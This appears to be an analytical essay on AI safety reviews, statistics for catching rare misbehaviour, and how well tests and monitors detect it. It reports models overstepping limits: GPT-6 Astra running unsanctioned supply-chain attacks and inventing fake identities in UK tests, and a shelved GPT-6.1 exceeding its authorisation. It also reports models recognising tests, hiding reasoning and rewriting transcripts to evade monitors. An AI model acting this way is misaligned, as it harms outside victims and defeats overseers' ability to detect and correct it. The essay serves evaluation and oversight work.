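OpenAI points out that its customers use its models with more protection. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents taking ExploitGym were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems when they ran with the software and system prompt from its products. This result is reassuring about ordinary use, but not about hacking tests, which have to run without some of those protections.

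### GPT-6 Astra: a bad result from outside

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model the company rated Critical for its hacking ability. OpenAI says that safeguards at that level must deal with the model acting without authorisation as well as with malicious users. Astra was also subject to the alignment tests that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face incident.

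When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks, it found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. In another of its tests, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to figures quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

On 28 September, the UK's AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they depend on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

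OpenAI knew about the problem before the public report. Socket noted in early September that Astra's system card described outside tests in which the model attempted these attacks and invented fake identities, but that the launch announcement did not mention the tests. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* discussed the institute's finding by 4 September, and OpenAI's log of changes to the card only begins on 9 September, so the finding must have been in the card at launch. OpenAI may not yet have had the final percentages.

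OpenAI released Astra despite the institute's result, but with stronger safeguards, including limits on its advanced hacking abilities and monitoring of all customer sessions in which it uses tools. In its overview of the system card, OpenAI attributes these safeguards to Astra's hacking ability, the Hugging Face incident and its experience of using the model internally, and doesn't mention the institute's result. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't show that the model is reliable in every setting. It also clarified which tests it had built after training and how one of them related to the Hugging Face incident.

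Both sets of results could be accurate. Most of OpenAI's simulated tasks were ordinary programming work, while the institute gave the model a hacking exercise without classifiers. The institute's figures also count only completed attacks, so they combine how often a model tries with how often it succeeds. Astra is much better at hacking than Sol, so part of the increase from 6.3% to 29.2% may come from attacks that Sol would have started but not finished, though that wouldn't make them any less dangerous to a victim.

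Unclear instructions explain Astra's behaviour less well than Sol's. When Sol took two unsanctioned actions in the institute's July test on the live internet, the institute had not explicitly told the agents how they could use their connection. According to OpenAI, the institute considers this a possible contributing cause. Futurum Group reports that Astra sometimes went out of scope even when the testers had made the scope explicit.

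Evaluation awareness makes both sets of results harder to interpret, and it had earlier kept Apollo Research from formally assessing Claude Opus 4.6. Forkast reports that Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Astra may therefore have behaved better than usual in OpenAI's tests, or worse than usual in the institute's.

Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, though mainly when researchers had instructed it to, and that it was less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra misbehaves less often overall, but the model's reasoning became less informative around the time the company made reading it a central safeguard.

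### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that OpenAI stopped

Less than four weeks after Astra's launch, Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI's own tests produced the bad result for GPT-6.1, which may explain why this review stopped a release when earlier ones had not. The fault was also the same kind that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. In April 2025, OpenAI had no test that could have blocked GPT-4o for flattery. Its tests missed the problem with the persistent model, and they showed an improvement in Astra, whose worst published result came from outside the company. By the time of the GPT-6.1 review, OpenAI also had alignment tests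 that could block a model, but the ones it described for Astra controlled wide use by staff and may not be the tests that GPT-6.1 failed.

The decision may also have been commercially easier. Customers already had Astra, so OpenAI was delaying an update rather than its main product. A similar result for Astra itself would have been a harder test of the new rules.

It is unclear whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both models. The UK institute had also found that Astra exceeded its authorised limits in more than a quarter of runs. OpenAI could reasonably give less weight to a hacking exercise with the classifiers off than to a test that resembled customers' work, but that defence depends on what GPT-6.1 did, how often, and in which tests. The news report does not provide enough information to settle this.

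Outsiders can verify very little about a release that a company stops. OpenAI normally publishes a system card when it launches a model, so a model that never launches would usually not get one. The public can examine in some detail the reviews that let a model through, but has to rely on the company's or a newspaper's account of reviews that stop a release. If OpenAI later releases a corrected version, it could publish both versions' scores on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, along with the pass mark and the date it set that mark.

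## How long a review must last and how many runs it needs

Anthropic's testers had one day with Mythos Preview before other staff could use it, and outside evaluators have had between three working days and about three weeks with other models. Whether these periods are long enough depends on how rare a behaviour the testers need to find, how many runs they can make in a day, and how much other work they have to do in the same time. A developer can estimate much of this before the review begins.

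### The chance of seeing a rare behaviour

Suppose a model shows some behaviour in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, so that what happens in one has no bearing on the others. The chance that a single run doesn't show the behaviour is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n runs shows it is (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

chance of seeing the behaviour at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Testers who want a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs with probability p in each run need enough runs, n, to bring the chance of missing it, (1 − p)^n, down to 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is almost equal to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so testers need about 3/p runs. For a behaviour that occurs in one run in 100, that is about 300 runs. A 99% chance takes about 4.6/p runs, or about 50% more.

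The same equation shows what testers can conclude from a clean result. After n runs with no sign of the behaviour, they can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. For example, 3,000 clean runs rule out rates above one in 1,000 at that confidence level, because a model with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing such a result. A model with a rate of one in 5,000 would still have a 55% chance of passing.

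In Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview's internal use, attempts to get round restrictions appeared in under 0.01% of completions and clear dishonesty in under 0.0002%. If these were rates per run, then for a 95% chance of seeing each behaviour, testers would need about 30,000 runs for attempts to get round a restriction and about 1.5 million for clear dishonesty.

But both published rates are upper bounds, so the behaviour may be rarer and testers may need more runs. They are also rates per completion, not per run. If the attempts to get round restrictions were scattered evenly over runs of a hundred completions, about one run in 100 would contain an attempt, and 300 runs would be enough. If they came in bursts that filled whole runs, only one run in 10,000 would contain any attempts, and testers would need all 30,000. The published figures don't show how the attempts were distributed,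 so a cautious reviewer would plan for 30,000 runs.

Testers who see a behaviour once know that it exists but know little about how common it is. If they find one case in 30,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about one in 1.2 million to one in 5,400. Comparing two versions of a model is harder. Testers would need about 235,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a rate had doubled from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000.

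### From runs to days

Suppose a developer can keep 500 agents working at once and each run takes four hours. That allows six rounds a day, or 3,000 runs. A behaviour that occurs in one run in 10,000 then has a 26% chance of appearing in a 24-hour review. The review would have to last ten days for that chance to reach 95%.

This assumes that every run could reveal the behaviour, which is optimistic. Suppose that only half the tests can provoke it, perhaps because the others never put an obstacle in the model's way, that 10% of runs are invalid because the harness broke, and that the monitor catches 80% of the cases that occur. The useful share of the runs is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 36%. The testers need about 83,000 runs instead of 30,000, and 28 days instead of ten. Their chance of catching the behaviour in the first 24 hours falls from 26% to 10%.

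| Runs that show the behaviour | Runs for a 95% chance | Time | Runs after losses | Time after losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 4 hours | 830 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 day | 8,300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 days | 83,000 | 28 days |
| 1 in 500,000 | 1.5 million | 500 days | 4.2 million | Nearly 4 years |

A 24-hour review with this capacity would be a good check for behaviour that occurs in one run in 100, but a poor one for anything much rarer. No realistic review period is long enough for behaviour as rare as one run in 500,000, so the developer has to find a test that provokes the behaviour more often or rely on monitoring after deployment.

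Improving the tests could shorten the review more than improving the monitor. If every test could provoke the behaviour, the 28 days would fall to 14, whereas a perfect monitor would cut only about six days.

A well-chosen scenario can reduce the number of runs needed by far more. In the hacking test that Anthropic built after its 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, so two runs would have given a 97% chance of seeing one. Even for the model with the lowest rate, 12%, 24 runs would have given a 95% chance. Anthropic's reviewers had time for that many runs, but they did not have the scenario.

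Reviewers need a few runs in difficult scenarios to learn what the model is capable of doing. Those runs can't measure how often a behaviour happens in ordinary use, so reviewers also need many runs on realistic work to estimate an upper limit on how often it happens.

### Why similar tasks count for less

The formula assumes independent runs, but testers usually repeat the same tasks. If a task can never provoke the behaviour, repeating it does not make testers more likely to see the behaviour.

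Suppose one task in 100 can provoke the behaviour, and each such task does so in one run out of 100. The overall rate is still one in 10,000. Testers who try 30,000 different tasks once each have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. If they run 100 tasks 300 times each, their chance is only 62%, about the same as from 9,600 independent runs. Repeating these tasks more often barely helps, because there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 can provoke the behaviour.

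Different tasks can also be too similar. A thousand tasks set in the same simulated company, with the same tools and permissions, may all lack the faulty tool that would have led the model to look for a workaround. A single fault in the harness can spoil them all. Runs can also influence each other directly, as when agents in the UK institute's test found messages that an earlier agent had left online.

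With a fixed number of runs, testers looking for an unknown behaviour should therefore usually add new tasks before repeating old ones. This takes more work, because someone has to write and check each new task, while repeating an old one needs only computing time.

### Work that more computers can't shorten

A developer could finish 30,000 runs in a day by running 5,000 agents at once instead of 500, but more computers would not make the rest of the review much faster. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, says evaluators also need time to design or adapt their tests, debug them and analyse the results.

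**Building tests.** Apollo Research needed new experiments to assess Claude Opus 4.6, and more computing power wouldn't have provided them. Developers can do much of this work before the review begins by building the tests and rehearsing them on earlier snapshots, as Anthropic wished it had done for Mythos Preview.

**Repairing the harness.** Testers discover many faults only when they read the first results. If they learn on the fifth day that a broken command has prevented agents from stopping, they may have to discard 15,000 runs. Faster computers would only produce the invalid runs sooner. Testers can find such faults with little effort by running a small trial and reading every transcript before they start the main set of runs.

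**Reading transcripts.** If the monitor flags 1% of 30,000 runs, people have 300 transcripts to read. At 20 minutes each, this takes 100 hours, or two and a half days for a team of five. With 83,000 runs, the same team needs about seven working days. Testers can reduce the work by setting the monitor to flag fewer runs, but it may then miss more real cases.

**Investigating a surprise.** Understanding one strange transcript can take longer than producing all the others. Anthropic took nearly six weeks to correct its first explanation of the Claude hacking incidents, even though it had the transcripts the whole time. If a review schedules no time for this work, it can finish on time only by leaving the surprise unexplained.

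If a new snapshot arrives on the eighth day of a ten-day review, the testers have 24,000 runs of a model the company no longer plans to release. A smaller set of tests on both versions can show whether the old results still apply to common behaviour, but it can't detect a change in how often the model does something that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

A single run can also take longer than the whole review. The Claude runs that attacked outside organisations involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a 24-hour review could not have completed the longest of them. Using more computers allows more runs at the same time but does not shorten each run.

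### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

If direct testing would take years, a developer might try to predict the rare behaviour from a smaller test. Jones and colleagues do this by estimating each test prompt's chance of producing the behaviour (its elicitation probability), instead of only recording whether it did so once.

If the model answers n prompts once each, and the i-th prompt has a probability pᵢ of producing the behaviour, then:

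chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula without the assumption that every run carries the same risk. To account for dangerous prompts that a small test misses, the researchers measure how fast the highest probability rises as they add prompts, and assume it keeps rising in the same way.

Suppose, for example, that the most dangerous prompt in a typical hundred has a 10^−6 probability of producing the behaviour, and the most dangerous in a typical thousand has a 10^−4 probability. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to about 2.67 at 10,000 prompts and 1.78 at 100,000. The most dangerous prompt in 100,000 would then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. Testers who tried each of their original thousand prompts once would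 almost certainly not have seen it.

The researchers convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that the highest scores will often rise in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

They tried the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of getting such instructions from any one of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Underestimating the danger is the worse error in a safety review. The method did so 34% of the time, compared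 with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst ones.

The researchers used 1,000 test prompts to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across a whole deployment, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. That is too imprecise to distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk. A developer could still learn from such a forecast that a behaviour absent from its tests will probably appear within the first 100,000 requests, which it couldn't learn from a test score of zero.

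The method depends on several assumptions:

- The test prompts must come from the same population as the prompts that users will send. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking, which used a different method, failed mostly because of a similar mismatch.
- The worst prompts in the test must already show the pattern that the still worse ones will follow. If the serious failures come from an unusual kind of prompt that the test doesn't contain, the line will point to the wrong place.
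- Users must not adapt. Someone trying to misuse a model will change a failed request and try again, and the experiments don't cover this.
- The deployment must not be too much larger than the test. The researchers checked forecasts for deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test. They expect the method to extend further, but have not shown that it does.

It is also harder to apply to agents. In most of their experiments, the researchers could calculate the probability of a particular answer directly from the model, which takes very little computing. They tested misaligned actions, such as seeking power, with multiple-choice questions. They warn that a model's choices on these questions may not match its behaviour on open-ended prompts.

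Nobody can calculate the probability of a four-hour run in the same way, because it depends on hundreds of actions and on how the environment responds to each. Testers would instead have to repeat every task many times. Running a thousand tasks 100 times each would take 33 days at 3,000 runs a day, and 100 runs of a task would almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a million runs. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to be among the worst. That would help, but forecasting currently looks much more useful for dangerous answers in a chat than for an agent that damages something hours into a job.

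### What the published standards say about time

The EU's Code of Practice, from July 2025, is the most specific. Its safety and security chapter, which covers models that could cause severe, large-scale harm, gives "at least 20 business days" as an appropriate period for testing most of these risks by most methods. The figure follows "for example", so it illustrates adequate time rather than setting a strict minimum. The right length depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The Code also calls for engineers who can find and fix software faults, and enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs.

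The same provisions apply to outside evaluators, whom developers who sign the Code must normally involve. Exceptions include models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, and developers that looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code suggests a public call lasting 20 business days as one way to look, so the search may take as long as the testing.

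Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply with the law in other ways. The European Commission says signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty. The Commission was due to gain powers to enforce the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview also says developers must complete the full assessment before they put a model on the market and run lighter tests at set points during its life. The four weeks therefore need not come before the company's own staff start using the model, which is when Mythos Preview caused its damage.

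AEF-1, a 2025 standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, has a similar figure. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the forum as a network of leading independent evaluation organisations. The standard, as quoted by miclchen, says that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for all the stages of evaluating a substantially novel system, which leaves room for a shorter test of a minor update.

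According to the summary in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), AEF-1 also calls for evaluators to have enough computing power for exploratory testing and to control the scope, the methods and how they present the results. These conditions can matter as much as the number of days a review lasts.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests much shorter periods, from days to a couple of weeks, with more testing where the danger is greater. A developer can compare a weaker model with an earlier one on standard benchmarks. If that isn't enough, it can test whether the model has the skills that novices now lack and would need to cause serious harm, such as practical laboratory work. The most demanding option is to simulate a large part of an attack with human participants, which takes longer but gives more realistic evidence. The Forum also says that the timing should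 reflect how easily the developer could reverse the deployment.

The Forum's figures are less relevant to the cases of 2025 and 2026 than they seem, because its report covers dangerous capabilities and explicitly excludes how to determine a model's alignment. If a model can build a working cyberattack on 20% of its attempts, 14 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it do so at least once. If a model publishes confidential files once in 10,000 runs, the same chance of seeing it requires about 30,000 runs. A fortnight may therefore be more than enough time to measure a model's capabilities but far too short to find rare behaviour.

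Twenty business days may not be enough for rare behaviour either. Suppose testers spend one of the four weeks building and debugging tests and another analysing the results. At 3,000 runs a day, the remaining 14 calendar days allow 42,000 runs. After the losses assumed earlier, these are equivalent to about 15,000 effective runs, which give a 78% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one run in 10,000, still far higher than the 10% chance from a single day of testing.

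### A fixed minimum or enough evidence?

Outsiders can check a fixed minimum review period by counting days from published dates, but they usually can't tell whether a developer's tests were any good. A fixed period also lets evaluators plan their staffing and prevents a manager under pressure from declaring on the third day that the evidence is sufficient. If all developers had to follow the same rule, none would gain an advantage by testing less.

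A minimum review length doesn't ensure enough testing, because a developer could meet a 20-day minimum by making 50 runs and waiting. The same minimum would hold up a small update as long as a model with entirely new abilities, and it might delay a safety fix. Developers also tend to plan around a minimum, so 20 days could become the normal length even for a model that needed 60.

The alternative is to end the review when the evidence is good enough, for example after 83,000 valid runs with no serious case and no unexplained result. This rewards preparation, since developers with finished tests and plenty of computing power can finish early. The review can also run longer if testing produces a surprising result.

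A target number of clean runs works only if the developer sets it before seeing any results. Otherwise the developer can stop whenever the results look good. The developer can also keep retesting until a version passes. Suppose a model misbehaves in one run in 10,000, and the developer requires 30,000 clean runs. The model has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer responds to each failure with a fix that does nothing and then restarts the test, the chance that some version passes within ten attempts is 40%. Developers should therefore report failed attempts along with the successful one, and show separately that a fix worked in the situations where the earlier version failed.

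The target number of runs should also depend on what the company will do with the model next. After 30,000 clean runs, with no losses, the rate could still be as high as one in 10,000. If a small group of staff will make 3,000 runs in the first week, the company should expect at most 0.3 cases. If customers will make three million runs a day, it could face 300 cases a day. The same result can therefore justify a limited trial but not a public launch. Jones and colleagues propose continuing the forecast during deployment, with real prompts, to estimate how much longer the model can be used at low risk, which would also add evidence as the number of users grows.

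An outside evaluator without clear access rights has a fixed review period in practice, even if the agreement calls it open-ended. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing these rights in advance, to make it harder for a developer to restrict access midway or stop evaluators from following up a worrying result. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to embedding independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges, but that limits on time and information still make it uncertain how strong their findings will be.

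Evaluators may also depend on a provider for computing power. Adan and colleagues say that credits from a provider give an evaluator only partial control over the resources an evaluation needs, because the provider can withdraw them. If the credits run out on the second day of a two-week extension, the extra time is of little use.

It is better to require both a minimum number of days and a target number of valid runs, and to end the review only when the reviewers have met both and explained any serious surprise. The minimum protects slow human work, which is the easiest to cut as a launch date approaches, and the target stops the developer from passing simply by waiting. For a new model that will act as an agent, 20 business days is a reasonable minimum before public release, mainly because building tests, reading transcripts and investigating surprises take weeks. Four weeks of runs could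 still miss some serious behaviour. A minor update could have a much shorter minimum if the developer can show that little has changed.

Requiring a four-week review before any internal use would be harder to justify, because staff also find problems that tests miss. A developer could test for a few days, then let a small group use the model for work where mistakes are easy to reverse while the longer review continues. That group's monitored runs would count towards the target number if the work was varied enough and the monitor's recall was known.

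## Checking that the tests would detect the behaviour

A developer's decision to plan 83,000 runs instead of 30,000 is based on three guesses: that half its tests can provoke the behaviour, that its monitor catches 80% of cases and that 10% of its runs are invalid. The developer can replace these guesses with measurements.

### Would the tests provoke the behaviour?

A test is more likely to provoke a behaviour if it puts the model in situations that it will meet in use. The replay method of Williams and colleagues, called deployment simulation, does this in five steps:

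1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting that imitates the live product.
3. Software searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the instructions for a grading model, which labels the replies. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
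5. After the release, the same grading model labels real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded Enterprise and API customers and any conversation with an attached file, so the results describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

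For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment and lying about what a tool had returned. They registered forecasts in March 2026 and replaced them in April, after improving the simulation. The model was already in use by then, but none of them had looked at the real rates, so they could not have fitted the forecasts to those rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast error across several releases was a factor of 1.5. If the forecast was 10 cases per 100,000 replies, the real rate would typically be about 7 or 15. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

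The simulation was better at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink. For prohibited content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, got 7 right. The simulation's one mistake was predicting less sexual content from GPT-5.2, when the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

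The simulation did less well against a simple baseline, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. It was more accurate than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories but no better overall, mainly because many rates hardly changed. However, a forecast of no change can never predict an increase in misbehaviour, and the simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially.

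Some of the simulation's errors would have misled a reviewer. Its forecast was off by a factor of 21 for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search. It also forecast that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance in 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, slightly below GPT-5.2's real rate of 12.6, but GPT-5.4's real rate was 32.1.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Any remaining difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulation, which explained most of the largest errors. If the simulation had imitated the live product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

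Better engineering won't remove every limit. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The recorded conversations also show how people used the old model. If the new model has a new tool, or is so capable that people give it much longer jobs, the recordings won't contain the situations that result.

Agents are even harder to test, because a single job can involve hundreds of commands, and a new model will issue different commands than the recorded model did. Running those commands on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. To keep the responses realistic, they gave it access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only versions of network services.

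They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. Another model then compared real and simulated continuations and guessed which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, which is close to chance.

This is good evidence that the simulated tools are realistic, but weaker evidence that the method can predict what a new agent will do over a long job. The method has the same weakness as Anthropic's replay of staff prompts, and it covers only the response to one user message. A simulation could have reproduced the hour that OpenAI's persistent model spent looking for a way out of its sandbox only if the simulated computer had a believable flaw for the model to find.

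Outside evaluators can run a rough version of the chat simulation without OpenAI's data. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. About 64% of the time, the simulation using public conversations correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less.

### Models that recognise the test

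A test can reproduce the right situation and still fail to provoke the behaviour if the model recognises it as a test. Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by showing transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of runs from conventional tests. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

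A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. They found such statements in 0.018% of real conversations and 26.8% of runs from a set of tests for scheming.

Anthropic looked for signs that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but did not write this down. It used a tool that turns the model's internal activity into short English descriptions, and checked whether those descriptions mentioned a test. It excluded transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing. Anthropic estimates that in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite, the model considered that it might be in a test without writing so.

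The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a transcript. The 29% appears to refer to separate conversations as the model saw them. Of single turns, 7.6% showed awareness of being tested, stated or unstated, and another 9.4% were unclear. Most whole investigations, which can each contain dozens of conversations, showed some awareness, though closing conversations in which the investigator model talked openly about the test may have inflated that share. Anthropic found unstated awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions.

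Anthropic considers the rate low enough that, together with its other evidence, it has a reasonably comprehensive picture of how the model behaves in unusual situations. But a second measure of awareness agreed only weakly with the first. Awareness was also especially common in scenarios about being shut down, having great autonomy when the stakes were high, or discovering wrongdoing, where testers particularly need the model to behave naturally. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in the model's scores on those scenarios.

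To suppress the awareness, the researchers first recorded the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, on pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether an agent recognised a test. Subtracting the average for one group from the average for the other gave a "direction" that roughly represents recognising a test. While the model ran, they adjusted its activity:

adjusted activity = original activity − 0.1 × direction

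They scaled the direction to about the typical size of the model's activity, so this push changed the activity by roughly 10%. With a much stronger push, the output started to degenerate. They did the same with directions for sensitivity to monitoring and for behaving differently when watched. Since any interference might change behaviour, they used random directions as a control.

In this experiment, an early version of Mythos Preview mentioned tests less and misbehaved moderately more, mostly by helping simulated users with harmful requests. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and power-seeking changed little. The model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without suppression.

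So Mythos Preview's good behaviour was probably not mainly due to its awareness of being tested. But mild suppression may leave much of that awareness in place, and Anthropic has no direct evidence that the technique would reliably expose a model that behaves well only in tests. Anthropic also did not use suppression in its most realistic audits, which gave the model real tools.

### Would the detectors flag it?

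Once a test has provoked the behaviour, a person or a program still has to notice it. A deployment simulation's accuracy is little evidence that they will, because the same grading model labels the replies before and after release. If the model misses half the cases both times, the predicted and measured rates will still match and the forecast will look accurate.

Williams and colleagues also concluded that GPT-5.4 had introduced no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate above about 1 in 35,000 replies. This conclusion relies on the assumption that their audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. Their evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but they acknowledge that this is a single, fairly common behaviour.

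A more direct check is to train a model to misbehave and see whether the auditors catch it. Researchers call such a model a model organism, after the animals that biologists use to study disease. By April 2026, Anthropic had run four exercises of this kind, and its audits had detected the misaligned models in all but the latest. Its earlier work had these results:

- Human investigators found and explained the problem in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had made subtly misaligned and hard to catch.
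- The automated behavioural audit rated four misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 as worse than the ordinary versions. A brief manual review found highly concerning deception in all four, but also some concerning behaviour in the ordinary versions.
- A person working with an automated agent identified all three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic had trained to undermine it, and accused neither of two harmless versions.

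In a related study, Anthropic gave models odd habits through their instructions instead of training. The automated audit identified seven out of ten without human help.

In the latest exercise, the model misbehaved only under conditions that built up over several sessions of use. The audit missed this because its tests never created those conditions, so its judge had no misbehaviour to flag. Anthropic's monitoring recognised the misbehaviour when it occurred, and its training monitor flagged the data that had produced it. But ordinary staff use at the time would not have created the conditions either. A model like this could pass the audit, work harmlessly for months, and start misbehaving when the company introduced a new tool or scaffold.

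The successes also involve very few models. An audit that catches only 37% of misaligned models would still catch three out of three about one time in 20. The exercise with Haiku was the only major one in which Anthropic worked hard to hide the misalignment. A model that became misaligned by accident might also look different from any that researchers have misaligned on purpose.

Testers can similarly measure a monitor's recall by running it on known cases. Anthropic ran a key part of its training monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks. For about 90% of the kinds of hack in the set, it flagged enough instances that the hack would have counted as a severe problem if it had appeared in training. The monitor can miss many instances of a common hack and still detect the problem, but a hack that happens only a few times may never be flagged often enough.

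A monitor can catch fewer cases when a model tries to hide what it did. Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of reward hacks that its monitor reliably caught. After a single attempt, the monitor still rated every transcript as severe. When Mythos Preview had up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the transcripts fell below the threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor.

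Anthropic also tested one of the monitors that read its staff's sessions with the model:

| Known cases | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Artificial transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Transcripts from an internal red-teaming exercise | 5 of 5 |
| Real transcripts of reckless or insecure behaviour | 5 of 7 |
| The best attack devised by a METR tester | About 0% |

The reckless behaviour resembles what the 24-hour review missed, but seven transcripts are too few to measure the monitor's recall for it. The monitor flagged five of the seven, which is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 29% to 96%. An earlier version flagged six of the seven but did worse on the artificial transcripts.

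In a small test, the filter between this monitor and the researchers passed four out of five red-teaming transcripts. If it passed reckless behaviour at the same rate, about 57% of such cases would reach a researcher (5/7 × 4/5). Anyone reading a clean result has to allow for this loss:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / (number of clean runs × recall)

With a recall of 57%, 30,000 clean runs rule out only rates above about one in 5,700, instead of one in 10,000.

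A review team can get a much better estimate of recall by planting known cases among the ordinary transcripts. If the monitor catches all 29 of 29 planted cases, the team can be 95% confident that recall for cases of that kind is at least 90%. The people who built the monitor should not have seen the planted cases. The cases also need to show the behaviour the team is looking for, because a monitor that always catches the theft of a model's weights may be poor at detecting careless deletion.

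### Did the harness work?

The computers that run a test can change its result even if the tasks and the scoring are sound. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), engineers ran the same model, harness and tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six computing resource settings, from strict limits to none. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of the work under the strictest limits, 2.1% with three times the resources, and 0.5% with no limits. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no limits than under the strictest. The gap between the top models on such benchmarks is sometimes smaller than that.

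Crashes explain only part of this. Tripling the resources removed most of the errors without clearly raising the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. The score improved mainly when the allowances were raised further, presumably because agents could then use solutions that needed more memory or computation. In a test of hacking skills, strict limits could therefore hide an ability that an attacker with a better computer could use.

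Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted Anthropic's method for setting each task's time, processing power and memory, and has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Most of the remaining errors are refusals or outputs that exceeded the length limit. A safety reviewer would want refusals counted separately because a refusal, unlike a crash, is evidence of how the model behaves.

*AgentBug-Smith* (2026) assembles 200 reproducible bugs from the software that runs agents, most of which is the scaffold in the sense used for Claude Code. Of these bugs, 31.5% involve the connection between the model and its tools, and 30.5% involve its context and memory. Either kind could make a capable model look incapable or forgetful, though these percentages don't show how often tests go wrong.

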